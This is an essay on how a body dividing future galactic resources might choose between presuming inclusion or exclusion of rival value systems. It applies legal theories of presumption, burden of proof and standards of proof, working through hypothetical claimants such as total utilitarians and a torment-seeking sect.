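# Presuming Inclusion or Exclusion: Which Value Systems Should Share in the Long-Term Future

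## The choice between two defaults

The presumption of inclusion and the presumption of exclusion are rival rules for dividing the resources of the distant future among people who disagree about what those resources are for. A presumption of inclusion gives a group a share unless someone shows that the group would do terrible things with it, while a presumption of exclusion gives the group nothing until someone shows that it would not do such things. The two rules agree when the evidence about a group is clear, so the choice between them matters only for doubtful cases, though there could be a great many of these.

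Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the very distant future matter a great deal. Many who write about it take seriously the idea that human beings or their successors will settle other stars and eventually other galaxies. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on who might end up with what in such a future, cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which humanity would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies by the time it met other expanding civilisations.

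Nobody knows whether any of this will happen. If it does, how a galaxy is used will depend largely on what the people who control it ultimately want. Here, a *value system* is a set of ultimate aims that would direct how its holders use resources. A *claimant* is a value system, together with the people or other beings who hold it, that seeks some of those resources. A *share* is what a successful claimant receives to use according to its own aims, such as a number of star systems or a whole galaxy.

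### Why values would still differ

The problem would solve itself if people with enough time and good enough advice came to agree about what is worth doing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several reasons to doubt that they will.

Present agreement between value systems is mostly agreement about means. Nearly everyone favours health and wealth because they help with nearly any aim. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure makes a life go well, can therefore campaign for the same hospitals as preference theorists, who think that getting what you want does. But if both had the power to create whatever lives they thought best, they would disagree about which to create. The hedonist's best life may approach an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, and by the preference theorist's standard a life may get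 worse as it approaches that state. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so the closeness of their views today is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it. Similarly, two walkers who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever directions they take, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

The main argument considers both the case where there are moral facts and the case where there are none. If there are moral facts, the truth about ethics may well strike most people as alien, and they may not be moved by it even after learning it, or may prefer not to learn it. If there are none, there is no particular reason to expect people with different starting points to arrive at the same views. Even two convinced utilitarians would still have to settle which experiences are best and what sort of brain or machine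 produces them most efficiently.

This is not proof. It relies heavily on the essay's premise that the very best futures are a narrow target, so that even small disagreements would lose much of the possible value. But even without that premise, the question of how to divide resources arises if some serious disagreements last, and it would take a remarkable degree of convergence to remove them all.

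### Moral trade

Lasting disagreement need not mean conflict, because people who want different things can often bargain, even over how to make the world better. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Its first example involves two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor, thinks that animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. They agree that he will give up meat and she will start giving 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Neither has changed the other's mind, but each thinks the world is better for the deal. Victoria has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul has sent several hundred dollars a year to a cause he believes in.

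Forethought applies the idea to dividing up galaxies. In its example, most people in a future society hold fairly common-sense values, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the sum of wellbeing in it. The common-sense majority turns the Milky Way into a utopia most people would recognise. The total utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach and fill them with as much wellbeing as they can. Each side gets a future very close to the best it could have hoped for, even if one side is a small minority.

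Both groups gain if each takes the region it values more. Suppose, using the proportions in *Stratified Utopia*, that the first group finds 99 per cent of everything it could want in the Milky Way and 1 per cent beyond it, while the total utilitarians find 1 per cent in the Milky Way and 99 per cent beyond. Suppose too that half a region is worth half as much as the whole. If the two groups split each region equally, each gets 50 per cent of what it could have had. If the first group instead takes the Milky Way and the total utilitarians take everything beyond it, each gets 99 per cent.

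The example works because one side happens to have local wants that are easy to satisfy, while the other hardly cares where its galaxies are. Forethought concedes that two groups who each want every galaxy, for different and very specific purposes, may have little to trade, so each would do about as well by keeping whatever it started with. *Stratified Utopia* favours the arrangement but gives something like it only about a 5 per cent chance of coming about and lasting. Groups with little to trade still have to live with some division of the galaxies, so the size of each starting share matters even more to them.

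### Why anyone would keep a claimant out

Both parties in the galaxy example are people one could live beside, but other claimants might not be. A group with a galaxy to itself could inflict cruelty on a scale that no tyrant has ever had the means for, and the terms of a bargain between groups would not by themselves prevent it.

Ord says a moral trade is sure to improve things only by the standards of the people who make it. By everyone else's standards it may make things worse, much as a factory sale can be good for buyer and seller but bad for the people downstream. He doubts that such harms would outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part, because many trades will also please bystanders. That is reasonable for trades involving vegetarianism and charity, but less reassuring for trades involving galaxies, for two reasons. First, the holder of a share can use it without anyone's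 further agreement, so a single bad decision at the start may govern an enormous number of lives. Second, the most likely victims have no say in the trade. They may be beings whom the holder later creates inside the share. Forethought mentions that digital minds might be designed never to complain about their servitude, and observes that much past moral progress came about because the people wronged could protest.

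The holders of some value systems would use a share of the future to do wrongs so grave that those systems ought to get none. This report calls such value systems *abhorrent* and all others *benign*, though it may be impossible to tell which kind a claimant holds. A benign value system can still be wasteful. Among the things people might want to do with vast wealth, Forethought lists building ever more shrines to oneself, knowing that they benefit nobody else. A galaxy of shrines would be a waste by almost any standard but the owner's, but a value system that favors building them is benign if nobody suffers in the process.

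The bar is deliberately low. A rule that excluded everyone whose plans looked worthless would let whoever had the most votes on what counts as worthwhile decide the future. Forethought lists this among the ways a good future could be lost, because a majority could ban something it does not much value even though a minority values it most.

### The two rules and the two errors

The two defaults can now have exact statements.

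- **Presumption of inclusion:** a claimant gets a share unless someone shows it to be abhorrent.
- **Presumption of exclusion:** a claimant gets no share until someone shows it to be benign.

Both rules depend on what someone can show, which may differ from what is true. A claimant either should or should not have a share, and the decision either includes or excludes it, so there are four possible outcomes.

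| | The claimant gets a share | The claimant gets no share |
|---|---|---|
| **Its value system is benign** | Correct | *Wrongful exclusion* |
| **Its value system is abhorrent** | *Wrongful inclusion* | Correct |

A wrongful inclusion gives a share of the future to an abhorrent value system, which harms whoever suffers there. A wrongful exclusion denies a share to a benign one, which deprives its holders and perhaps the beings who would have lived well under their care. Either rule can lead to either error, because evidence can mislead. The rules differ in how they treat *inconclusive cases*, the claimants that nobody has shown to be either abhorrent or benign. A presumption of inclusion gives all of them a share, while a presumption of exclusion gives them none.

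No published work seems to present the choice in these terms, so anyone asking the question has to combine work on moral trade, toleration and the law of proof.

### Three claimants

The first claimants to consider are the total utilitarians from the galaxy example, who want distant galaxies and make no claim on anybody's home. Their philosophy has a long written record, so an assessor has plenty of evidence. Their plans may still look very odd to outsiders. *Stratified Utopia* describes possible regions filled with vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria, where perhaps nobody could be said to make a choice. Many people would find this bleak, but that does not make it abhorrent, and on the ordinary understanding of what total utilitarians want, these claimants are benign.

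The second is a sect whose members believe that heretics deserve endless torment. Cederborg (2023) describes it in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* as a tiny number of fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic. They want all heretics to suffer as much as possible because they think it right, not as a bluff or a bargaining tactic. If they would act on that wish, given a galaxy in which to create heretics and punish them, their value system is about as clearly abhorrent as one could construct. But Cederborg also remarks that the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell is common, and most people who have held it have been content to leave the matter to God, so an assessor who knows only the sect's creed does not yet know what its members would do with a share.

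The third is a newly formed group with unfamiliar aims and no record of cruelty or of anything else. Its members may have altered their own minds, and what they say they want may make little sense to anyone else. *Stratified Utopia* borrows an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something that their admirers cannot explain to the rest of us. It is unclear whether anything in this system is conscious or suffers. Such claimants might not be rare. Forethought expects that some people will enhance their bodies and others will copy their minds into computers and then rewrite them into many different forms, so groups that began much alike could become unable to understand one another.

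The two defaults treat these three groups differently. The total utilitarians probably get their galaxies under either, although they could fail a strict enough standard of proof. Whether the sect gets a share depends on whether its creed is enough to justify excluding it. There is no evidence for or against the new group, so the default alone decides whether it is included.

### Who would apply the rule

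Some ways of dividing the future leave no room for such a rule. *Stratified Utopia* discusses five ways to divide it: a market, a war, a bargain, a machine that works out what humanity would want, and an autocrat who pleases himself. Armies fight without first judging whether the enemy is benign, and an autocrat doesn't have to make that judgment either. A rule about admission needs a body that can grant or withhold a share and is willing to bind itself in advance.

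A treaty body for space resources is one candidate. Without a treaty, whoever reaches a resource first will probably keep it. The alternatives include common ownership and equal shares for everyone. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) prefer ordinary property rights in medium-sized bundles, even if the first arrivals get them, because trade will later move resources to whoever values them most. This is a fairly strong argument about efficiency, but it also shows why a market leaves the question of exclusion open, since the sect could be the user that values a galaxy most and will pay most for it.

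The choice between presuming inclusion and presuming exclusion could also arise at a constitutional convention. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future of many self-governing planets inside a hierarchy of federations, where the widest federation makes the weakest demands and large regions agree on little more than the ground rules for peaceful relations. The convention would have to write those rules and decide whether outsiders have any say in how a planet treats its own inhabitants.

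The designers of a decision procedure would face the same question in a more abstract form, because they would have to say whose wishes go into it. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as having a very advanced AI do what existing humans would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. The fanatics in Cederborg's thought experiment are a problem for one version that includes everybody's wishes.

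All three bodies would meet claimants like the new group, and better investigation would resolve some of these cases but not all. The uncertainty is about how people will behave with powers they have never had, over periods that no record covers. A body can't avoid the choice by postponing its decision, because the claimant has no share while the body waits for better evidence, which is what a presumption of exclusion prescribes.

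## What a presumption is, and what it is not

A presumption is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose account much later work builds on, gives the rule this form in "On Presumption" (1983): given P, proceed as if Q were true, unless or until there is sufficient reason to believe that Q is false. One of her examples, repeated in Godden's *Presumptions in argument* (2011), is the legal presumption that a child born to married parents is legitimate. Here P is the birth within the marriage and Q is the child's legitimacy. A court dividing an inheritance treats the child as legitimate unless someone produces good enough evidence against it.

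Both defaults for dividing the future have this form, where P is the fact that a claimant seeks a share. Under a presumption of inclusion, the body in charge proceeds as if the claimant's value system were benign, and under a presumption of exclusion, as if it were abhorrent.

Ullmann-Margalit meant her rules for people with a practical decision to make. Godden and Walton (2007) point out in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* that anyone else can reserve judgment. A judge dividing an estate has to settle a question of legitimacy one way or the other, even if a historian tracing the family tree could leave it open. Similarly, a body that allocates galaxies has to reach a decision about the newly formed group with its mirrors and patterns of light, even if a philosopher can stay undecided.

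### Why have a rule, and why this one

Justifying a presumption takes two stages. The first explains why there should be a rule at all: a decision must be made, and the evidence is missing or conflicting. The second explains why the rule should favor one answer over its opposite. The need to decide cannot settle this, because a judge could decide just as quickly under a rule that presumed every child of married parents to be illegitimate. Ullmann-Margalit allows this second justification to be epistemic, moral or procedural.

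An epistemic justification for presuming Q from P is that Q is usually true when P is, as when the law presumes that a husband is the father of a child born in the marriage. A moral justification is that wrongly acting on Q does less harm than wrongly failing to act on it. The presumption of innocence needs a moral justification because probability doesn't support it. Prakken and Sartor observe in *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof* that most people accused of crimes are in fact guilty. A procedural justification is that the presumption helps keep an institution working. For example, the law presumes that someone who has been missing for long enough is dead. This is probably true, but the main point of the rule is to let the heirs inherit without waiting for a body to be found.

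With galaxies, the first stage is easy and nearly all the dispute is about the second. An epistemic argument for either default would require the *base rate*, which is the proportion of all claimants that are abhorrent. A moral argument would require the *cost ratio*, which is how many times worse a wrongful inclusion is than a wrongful exclusion. The two could favor different defaults, since abhorrent claimants might be very rare and yet do enormous damage whenever one was included. A procedural argument might depend on which side can more easily supply the evidence.

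Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop with whom most modern discussions of presumption begin, hoped to avoid this second stage. He thought that a moderate amount of common sense would show anyone where the presumption lay. Godden and Walton complain that this leaves presumptions without any real foundation. The galaxy example supports their complaint, because common sense seems to supply two conflicting presumptions and no way to choose between them. Whately believed in a presumption against every change, which favours leaving an unclaimed galaxy unclaimed. But he also thought that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must prove it necessary, and this favours letting the new group have the galaxy.

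### Acting on a claim without believing it

A presumption rule only permits people to treat something as true for the decision in front of them. Ullmann-Margalit wrote, in a line that Godden quotes, that such a rule "neither requires nor entitles one to believe" the thing presumed. So "presume that she is innocent" does not mean "believe that she is innocent", though it is natural to hear it that way.

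Legal scholars have argued over a more technical version of the same confusion, which equates the presumption of innocence with a juror's starting odds. In Bayesian models of proof, a juror starts with *prior odds* that the defendant is guilty. Each new piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of finding that evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by the probability of finding it if she is not. The juror multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get new odds. The American judge Richard Posner proposed that an unbiased juror should start with odds of 1 to 1.

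The evidence scholar Friedman, in *A presumption of innocence, not of even odds*, replies that even odds are arbitrary as well as incompatible with the presumption of innocence. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mixture of red, powder-blue and royal-blue balls. If the possibilities are red and blue, treating them as equally likely gives odds of 1 to 1 that the first ball drawn is red. If the possibilities are the three colours, the odds are 1 to 2, though nothing in the urn has changed. Similarly, if the new group is either benign or abhorrent, it seems to have an even chance of being benign. But if abhorrent groups are divided into those that would torment creatures of their own making and those that would attack their neighbours, the chance drops to one in three, so ignorance about the group does not determine how likely it is to be benign.

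Friedman's quarrel there is with the number. Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, denies that the presumption is a probability of any size. He gives three reasons:

- Jurors probably cannot make themselves believe in a defendant's innocence when they have no evidence for it.
- Nobody ever asks them whether she is innocent. They have to say whether the prosecution has proved her guilt, and an acquittal leaves open whether she did it.
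- Judges tell jurors to go on presuming innocence until the proof is complete. As an instruction about belief this would be absurd, since it would require them to hold their opinion still while the evidence piled up and then change it all at once.

Laudan thinks jurors should start a trial by accepting that they have not yet seen any proof of guilt, which is easy to believe because it is true. He holds this view even though about 80 per cent of people who go to trial are convicted and he thinks most defendants are guilty.

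A prior also protects much less than people expect a presumption to. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) proves that, if conviction requires a probability above 50 per cent, Posner's even odds guarantee only that a juror will not convict before hearing any evidence. A juror who follows Posner could still be certain to convict as soon as the first witness has spoken.

Suppose a body dividing galaxies has good reason to think that one in ten groups like the new one is abhorrent, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. An inspector then finds something in the light patterns that is three times as likely to appear in an abhorrent group as in a benign one. The odds become 3 to 9, which is a 25 per cent chance that the group is abhorrent. Everyone on the body should arrive at this figure, whichever default its charter contains.

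Now suppose that the body treats its default as a prior. If it presumes inclusion, it might start with a 1 per cent chance that the group is abhorrent, and the inspector's finding would raise this to about 3 per cent. If it presumes exclusion, it might start at 99 per cent and finish at 99.7 per cent. Two bodies that read the same report would disagree wildly about a matter of fact, and neither would have evidence for its starting figure. The base rate can be a good reason to adopt one default over the other, but the default itself is not evidence about any particular claimant.

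Some presumptions help people find out what is true. People trust their eyes and memories until they have a specific reason for doubt, and would learn very little if they didn't. Philosophers call presumptions like these *cognitive*, and call a presumption *practical* if its purpose is to guide a decision. The defaults for dividing the future are practical. Suppose a traveller reports that the new group is gentle, and the body then discovers that he never went there. The cognitive presumption that people tell the truth no longer supports his report, and the body should drop any belief based on it. The practical default still applies, because it is meant for decisions made in ignorance.

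Engel (2021), in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, thinks this division is too neat. When the journalist Henry Morton Stanley greeted the missing explorer in 1871, he had evidence about who the man was, thought he was right, and was ready to be corrected. Engel calls this an *inquiring attitude*, which is partly a matter of belief and partly of action. That describes Stanley well, but it fits an allocating body less well. The body can give the new group a galaxy without thinking the group is probably benign, as long as nobody has proved that it isn't.

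### Who has to prove what

The *burden of proof* lies on the side that loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. Lawyers call this the burden of persuasion, and Prakken and Sartor distinguish it from two other burdens. The *burden of production* is a duty to bring some evidence at a certain stage, and a party that fails to do so loses the point without any weighing of the two sides. A party has the *tactical burden* whenever it would probably lose if no more evidence came in, and this burden can pass back and forth many times in a case.

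The choice of default settles only who bears the burden of persuasion, which is the objector under a presumption of inclusion and the claimant under a presumption of exclusion. A body that presumes inclusion could still require the new group to file a full description of its machines, and reject the group if it filed nothing. Once the group had filed, objectors would still have to show that its value system was abhorrent. If one of them showed that some of the light patterns resembled activity in a brain in pain, the group would have the tactical burden and would be wise to answer. Its answer would only need to leave the matter in doubt for the group to get the galaxy.

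Some presumptions are less durable. Italian tax law presumes that a sale of property between spouses is really a gift, and Prakken and Sartor imagine a husband who can show that his wife paid him the full price of a house by cheque. The presumption then no longer applies, and the tax office needs its own evidence, perhaps that he gave the money back. Godden recommends a similar rule for ordinary argument. He and Walton compare a presumption to a bubble that bursts as soon as someone produces relevant evidence against it. The burden of proof then returns to whoever wants to assert the claim.

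A bubble of this kind would make a poor presumption of inclusion. Someone could find a little evidence against almost any strange group, and the group would then have to prove itself benign, just as it would under a presumption of exclusion. For the two defaults to be real alternatives, each has to last until the body has heard everything and decides.

### How strong the proof must be

The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for a side to meet its burden. The lowest of the familiar legal standards is the balance of probabilities. Prakken and Sartor say that an argument can win on this standard if it is "just a little bit stronger" than its rival. Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires much stronger evidence. Courts rarely put figures on these standards, but figures make it easier to see how a standard works together with a default. The table shows who gets a share, assuming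 that the body has estimated the chance that a claimant is abhorrent.

| Proof needed to overturn the default | Presumption of inclusion gives a share if the chance is | Presumption of exclusion gives a share if the chance is |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 50 per cent or less | under 50 per cent |
| At least 80 per cent | under 80 per cent | 20 per cent or less |
| At least 95 per cent | under 95 per cent | 5 per cent or less |

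In the first row, the defaults disagree only about a claimant whose chance of being abhorrent is 50 per cent. The new group, at 25 per cent, gets its galaxy under either default. With a standard of 80 per cent, the defaults disagree about every claimant between 20 and 80 per cent, and the new group gets a galaxy only if the body presumes inclusion. In general, if overturning the default takes a probability of *s*, the defaults disagree over a range of probabilities 2*s* − 1 wide, which is zero when *s* is 0.5 and 0.9 when *s* is 0.95. People who argue about the defaults without mentioning a standard may therefore disagree about almost no claimants or about almost all of them.

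A charter's default is a poor guide to how readily it admits claimants, because the two defaults can come with different standards of proof. For example, one charter could presume inclusion but exclude any claimant that objectors show has a 10 per cent chance of being abhorrent. Another could presume exclusion but admit any claimant that is more likely benign than not. The first charter would keep the new group out, and the second would let it in.

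On Ullmann-Margalit's account, the stronger the reasons for a presumption, the more evidence it should take to rebut it. How bad each error would be therefore affects both who should bear the burden of proof and how much proof to require. If wrongly including a value system is far worse than wrongly excluding one, that is a reason to put the burden on the claimant and to ask for strong proof that it is benign. If the two errors are equally bad, there is no moral reason of this kind for either default, and little reason to require more than proof on the balance of probabilities.

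This arithmetic requires the body to arrive at a single probability, but it may have no inspector's report on the new group and no record of similar groups. An assessor might be able to justify only a range, such as a 10 to 70 per cent chance that the group is abhorrent. Neither side has then shown that its view is more likely than not, so the default applies even under the lowest standard.

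## What would have to be proved, and who could prove it

To show that a value system is abhorrent, an objector has to establish that its holders would do some grave wrong with a share. One good piece of evidence may be enough, such as a doctrine that demands cruelty, a record of cruelty wherever the holders have had power, or a plan they have published. To show that its own value system is benign, a claimant has to establish that the holders would do no such wrong anywhere in the share for as long as they keep it, which seems to require examining everything they might do with it.

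If the claimant's task is impossible, a presumption of exclusion simply keeps everyone out, because no claimant could ever rebut it.

### Proving a negative

The journalist Tom Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, thinks tasks of this kind are impossible. He complains about people who want proof that a new technology does no harm. Researchers can look for harm in every way they can think of and find none, but some may still exist, just as a black swan may exist however many white ones people have seen.

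The philosopher Steven Hales disagrees in *You Can Prove a Negative*. His quickest argument is that any claim can be restated as a negative, so if you can prove that you exist, you can prove that you are not nonexistent. This is correct but little help to a claimant, whose benignity is hard to prove because the claim is so broad, not because it is negative. Anyone can check in a second that there is no elephant in this room, but the positive claim that all swans are white is much harder to establish.

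His better argument is about induction, which means drawing general conclusions from limited observations. If people have searched the world for Bigfoot and found nothing credible, there is probably no Bigfoot. A believer can always reply that it may be hiding in the next stand of trees, but observation can't make positive claims certain either, even the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow. Neither side in a dispute over a galaxy can be certain, since the objector is making a prediction too.

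Standage is right that nobody can show that a value system is definitely safe. But meeting a standard of proof only requires showing that it is safe with some probability, perhaps 95 per cent, and a search that finds no evidence of danger can sometimes do that.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Tuzet (2015) gives a standard example of the argument from ignorance fallacy: there is no scientific proof that silicone breast implants are unsafe, so they are safe. The argument leaves out how hard anyone looked for that proof. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat textbook cases like this as weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones, so better evidence of the same kind could make them strong.

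According to an essay in Read the Sequences, an online collection of Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning, failing to observe something is strong evidence against a cause if the cause would very probably have produced the observation, and weak evidence if it would rarely have done so.

Suppose that 1,000 groups apply for galaxies and 100 of them are abhorrent. A thorough search exposes 90 of the 100 and never wrongly accuses a benign group. That leaves 900 benign groups and 10 abhorrent ones, so each remaining group has about a 1 per cent chance of being abhorrent. If a careless search exposes only 10 of the 100, that chance is about 9 per cent. If the body requires 95 per cent confidence that a group is benign, passing the thorough search is therefore sufficient proof, but passing the careless one is not. If half of all applicants were abhorrent, a search would have to expose about 95 per cent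 of them to meet the same standard.

Brewer objects in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* that this account doesn't fit the sciences of the distant past, where researchers draw conclusions from missing evidence even though they had little chance of finding any. He thinks this is justified because it helps them investigate related assumptions. An inspector visiting the newly formed group could use this advice. If she finds no sign of pain in its patterns of light, she should ask whether her instruments could detect pain in such a system. The advice is less useful to a body that has to decide now, because a good reason to investigate further doesn't make the group any more likely to be benign.

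A search can also miss things systematically. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates such selection effects with a fishing net whose holes are too wide to catch small fish, even in a lake full of them. An assessor who reads only what claimants publish will likewise find few of those who keep their plans to themselves.

### Where an assessor could look

Hostile philosophers have searched hard for the most horrible thing that total utilitarianism could require. They have found, among other candidates, that the theory would permit tormenting a few beings if this raised total wellbeing enough. Because of their work, an assessor knows she must judge how likely that is when a galaxy's owners can design almost everything in it and torment would normally lower the total. There is no such critical literature on the new group, so finding nothing alarming in its texts shows very little.

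Conduct is harder to fake than doctrine, and how claimants treat those who can't retaliate, such as prisoners, animals and their own dissenters, is probably the most informative part of it. But claimants have built their records among neighbours, police and rivals, and a galaxy of their own might contain none of these. Hales mentions that the claim that all swans are white looked well supported until people found black ones in Australia. Claimants' good behaviour without great power could be similarly unrepresentative of how they would behave with it.

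A claimant can reduce what it has to prove by making commitments. If it accepts permanent inspection, or gives everyone in its share the means to leave, it has to prove only that the arrangement would hold, rather than what it would want in every possible situation. Proving that an arrangement would hold for a million years is still difficult, but people have some experience of designing institutions and almost none of predicting what rewritten minds will want.

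An assessor could also test whether a claimant's aims survive reflection by presenting the people who hold them with hard cases and unwelcome consequences and seeing what they give up. Some members of the sect might abandon their wish to torment heretics once they understood what the torment would be like. Most believers in hell have left punishment to God, but other members of the sect might reason their way out of that restraint. If Forethought is right that reflection need not lead people to the same values, an assessor can't assume that it makes them kinder.

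Some value systems are much easier to prove benign than others. People who want to fill a galaxy with shrines to themselves have a fixed plan, so an assessor mainly has to check that neither the shrines nor the builders can suffer. A society that intends to keep thinking and do whatever it concludes is best has no fixed plan to check. A strict presumption of exclusion would therefore tend to favour people with narrow, rigid aims over people who are willing to change their minds. This is awkward for anyone who hopes the long-term future will contain moral progress.

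### Who has the evidence

Claimants usually know more about their own aims than anyone else does. They have access to their private discussions, unpublished plans and the designs of their machines, and could quickly disclose what an objector might need years to discover. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on the claimant.

*Allocating the Burden of Proof* (Hay, 1997) uses a model of a lawsuit to show that putting the burden on the plaintiff, as courts nearly always do, can be wasteful. The usual explanation for the practice is that it saves trouble. In the model, both sides know whether the claim is good, either could prove the truth to the court, and every dispute goes to trial. A plaintiff with a bad claim would never sue, because she would lose whoever had the burden. Every claim that reached court would therefore be good, and making plaintiffs prove them would waste money. If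 defendants had the burden, nobody would have to present evidence and the court would make no mistakes.

Similarly, if abhorrent claimants were certain that the body would catch them, they wouldn't apply, and the body could admit every applicant without asking for proof. But the assumptions are unrealistic for galaxies, because objectors often can't get the evidence and claimants may be wrong about themselves. The new group, for example, may honestly not know whether anything in its patterns of light can suffer. Claimants being wrong about themselves is one of the conditions under which Hay thinks there can be a case for putting the burden of proof on the plaintiff.

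In Hay's fuller analysis, a burden of proof does more damage when the party bearing it finds evidence difficult to obtain, is likely to be in the right, has a great deal at stake, or would suffer an error that would harm society. Claimants can obtain evidence easily, which is a reason to place the burden on them. But they also have a galaxy at stake and, if most of them are benign, are usually in the right, which are reasons to place it on the objectors. Claimants' better access to evidence therefore supports a presumption of exclusion but is not enough to justify one.

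Objectors may have motives other than safety. *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, an open textbook chapter from the CAUL OER Collective, says that people who claim something is safe should generally have to prove it, but warns that this invites malicious objections. For example, if a medicine has been in use for ten years, its maker cannot conclusively prove that it has no side effects that take longer to appear. A rival who wanted the new group's galaxy could likewise keep suggesting remote dangers, and might be glad to have the group spend centuries answering them.

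Claimants also have a motive to deceive. The sect in Cederborg's example is open about wanting heretics to suffer, but a more prudent sect would talk about moral education instead. Benign and abhorrent groups would both say they were benign, so the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1, in the last section's terms, and should hardly change anyone's estimate. Claimants have the best evidence about their own aims, but an assessor can rely on it only if an abhorrent group would find it hard to fake.

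### Making claimants speak

Contract law can make people disclose information they would rather withhold. When a contract doesn't cover some situation, the law fills the gap with a default rule. Lawmakers can choose the rule most parties would have wanted, which lawyers call a *majoritarian* default. A law-and-economics encyclopedia hosted by FindLaw contrasts this with *information-forcing* or *penalty* defaults, which lawmakers design so that the parties will replace them.

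Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea of a penalty default in 1989, and their best-known illustration is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A broken shaft had stopped a mill, and the carrier taking the shaft away for replacement was late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because he had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a miller who wants protection against large losses from a delay has to tell the carrier about them beforehand. The carrier can then take more care and charge more for it.

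A presumption of exclusion could similarly give the new group a reason to open its machines to inspectors and explain what the patterns are for, because it would get nothing by keeping quiet. Drug and chemical laws rely on this incentive when they make manufacturers supply test data. Under a presumption of inclusion, a group with something to hide would do best to write nothing down and leave objectors to search for evidence. A group that published its doctrines honestly would be giving its opponents material to use against it.

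The carrier can believe a miller who says that delay would be expensive, because the miller pays a higher price for saying so, but the sect loses nothing by saying that it is gentle. Even in contract law, a customer with unusual risks may prefer to stay silent and keep the price that everyone else pays. Forcing claimants to speak will produce plenty of information, but some of it will be false unless they stand to lose by lying.

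### A test that would separate them

Suppose a galaxy is worth 100 units to a benign group and 100 to the sect, each by its own standards. The body offers the galaxy to anyone who passes a test, and nobody can cheat. A group will take the test if it values the galaxy more than what it must give up to pass.

| Test | Cost to the benign group | Cost to the sect | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a promise of good conduct | 0 | 0 | Both |
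| Pay a large fee | 60 | 60 | Both |
| Pay an enormous fee | 120 | 120 | Neither |
| Look after heretics kindly, under inspection | 20 | 120 | Only the benign group |

Only the last test separates the two. In general, a test works if an abhorrent claimant would lose more by passing it than its share is worth to it, while a benign claimant would lose less. It isn't enough for the test to be more unpleasant for the sect than for the other claimant. If the sect lost 90 by looking after heretics, it would still do so to get the galaxy.

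That is a serious problem when the prize is so large. Suppose a year of being kind to heretics is ten times as bad for the sect as a year of owning the galaxy is good. A hundred-year test would then cancel out the benefit of a thousand years of ownership. If the sect is patient and expects to keep the galaxy for a billion years, that is a trivial sacrifice. The test would have to last more than a hundred million years to deter it. Fanatics who value a galaxy more than ordinary people do would put up with an even longer test.

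A better approach may be to make the share worth less to abhorrent claimants. If inspectors stayed permanently and could stop any torture, the galaxy might be worth only 5 to the sect but still 90 to the benign group. Requiring each applicant to give up something it values at 10 would then deter only the sect. But if the sect expects the inspectors to lose their authority after ten thousand years, it will apply and wait.

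Tests can also wrongly exclude benign groups. A harmless order that regards privacy as sacred might count inspection as a loss of 130 and go without its galaxy. This kind of test also depends on what claimants believe about themselves. If the new group wrongly believes that its patterns of light can't suffer, it will accept the test as readily as a group that is right.

### Who comes forward

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the burden of proof affects which cases arise as well as how tribunals decide them. If courts require less evidence before punishing someone, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless acts that could look harmful, an effect he calls *chilling*. For example, a doctor who fears a mistaken malpractice judgment may avoid high-risk patients. The best threshold depends on how many acts of each kind a change would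 prevent and how much harm or good those acts would do. A court can't learn this from the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

Requiring stronger evidence of wrongdoing can increase the number of people a court wrongly punishes, because more people then do harmless things that look suspicious, and more of them end up in court. Statistics on outcomes can also mislead. If a law deterred every harmful act, the only people punished under it would be innocent. Similarly, a body that allocated galaxies could find that every claimant it had rejected was benign, possibly because its rule had deterred all the abhorrent ones.

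Deciding whether to give someone a galaxy is closer to granting a licence than to punishing a crime, and Kaplow analyses licences separately. In his analysis, a tribunal should consider how common harmful and harmless applicants are, how well the evidence tells them apart, and how much is at stake in each kind of error. He would demand more assurance from someone who wants to drive hazardous cargo than from an ordinary driver. The balance of harms and benefits sets the threshold, so the default matters only for breaking ties. A body that could reliably quantify these factors for every claimant would therefore have little use for a presumption of inclusion or exclusion.

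Kaplow's simplest licensing model leaves out the cost of applying. He explains that if this cost is added, a claimant will apply only if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of the share, exceeds the cost. Suppose a hearing costs 10 and a galaxy is worth 100. A strange but benign group with a 30 per cent chance of success will apply. If a stricter rule cuts its chance to 5 per cent, it will not apply. The body will then have no record of the loss, because it never rejected the group.

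The effect could begin long before anyone applies. Kaplow notes that licensing rules influence who studies medicine and which drugs companies try to develop. People deciding whether to rewrite their own minds might avoid changes that a future assessor would find hard to understand, including harmless and valuable ones. A presumption of exclusion would probably discourage such changes more than a presumption of inclusion with the same standard of proof.

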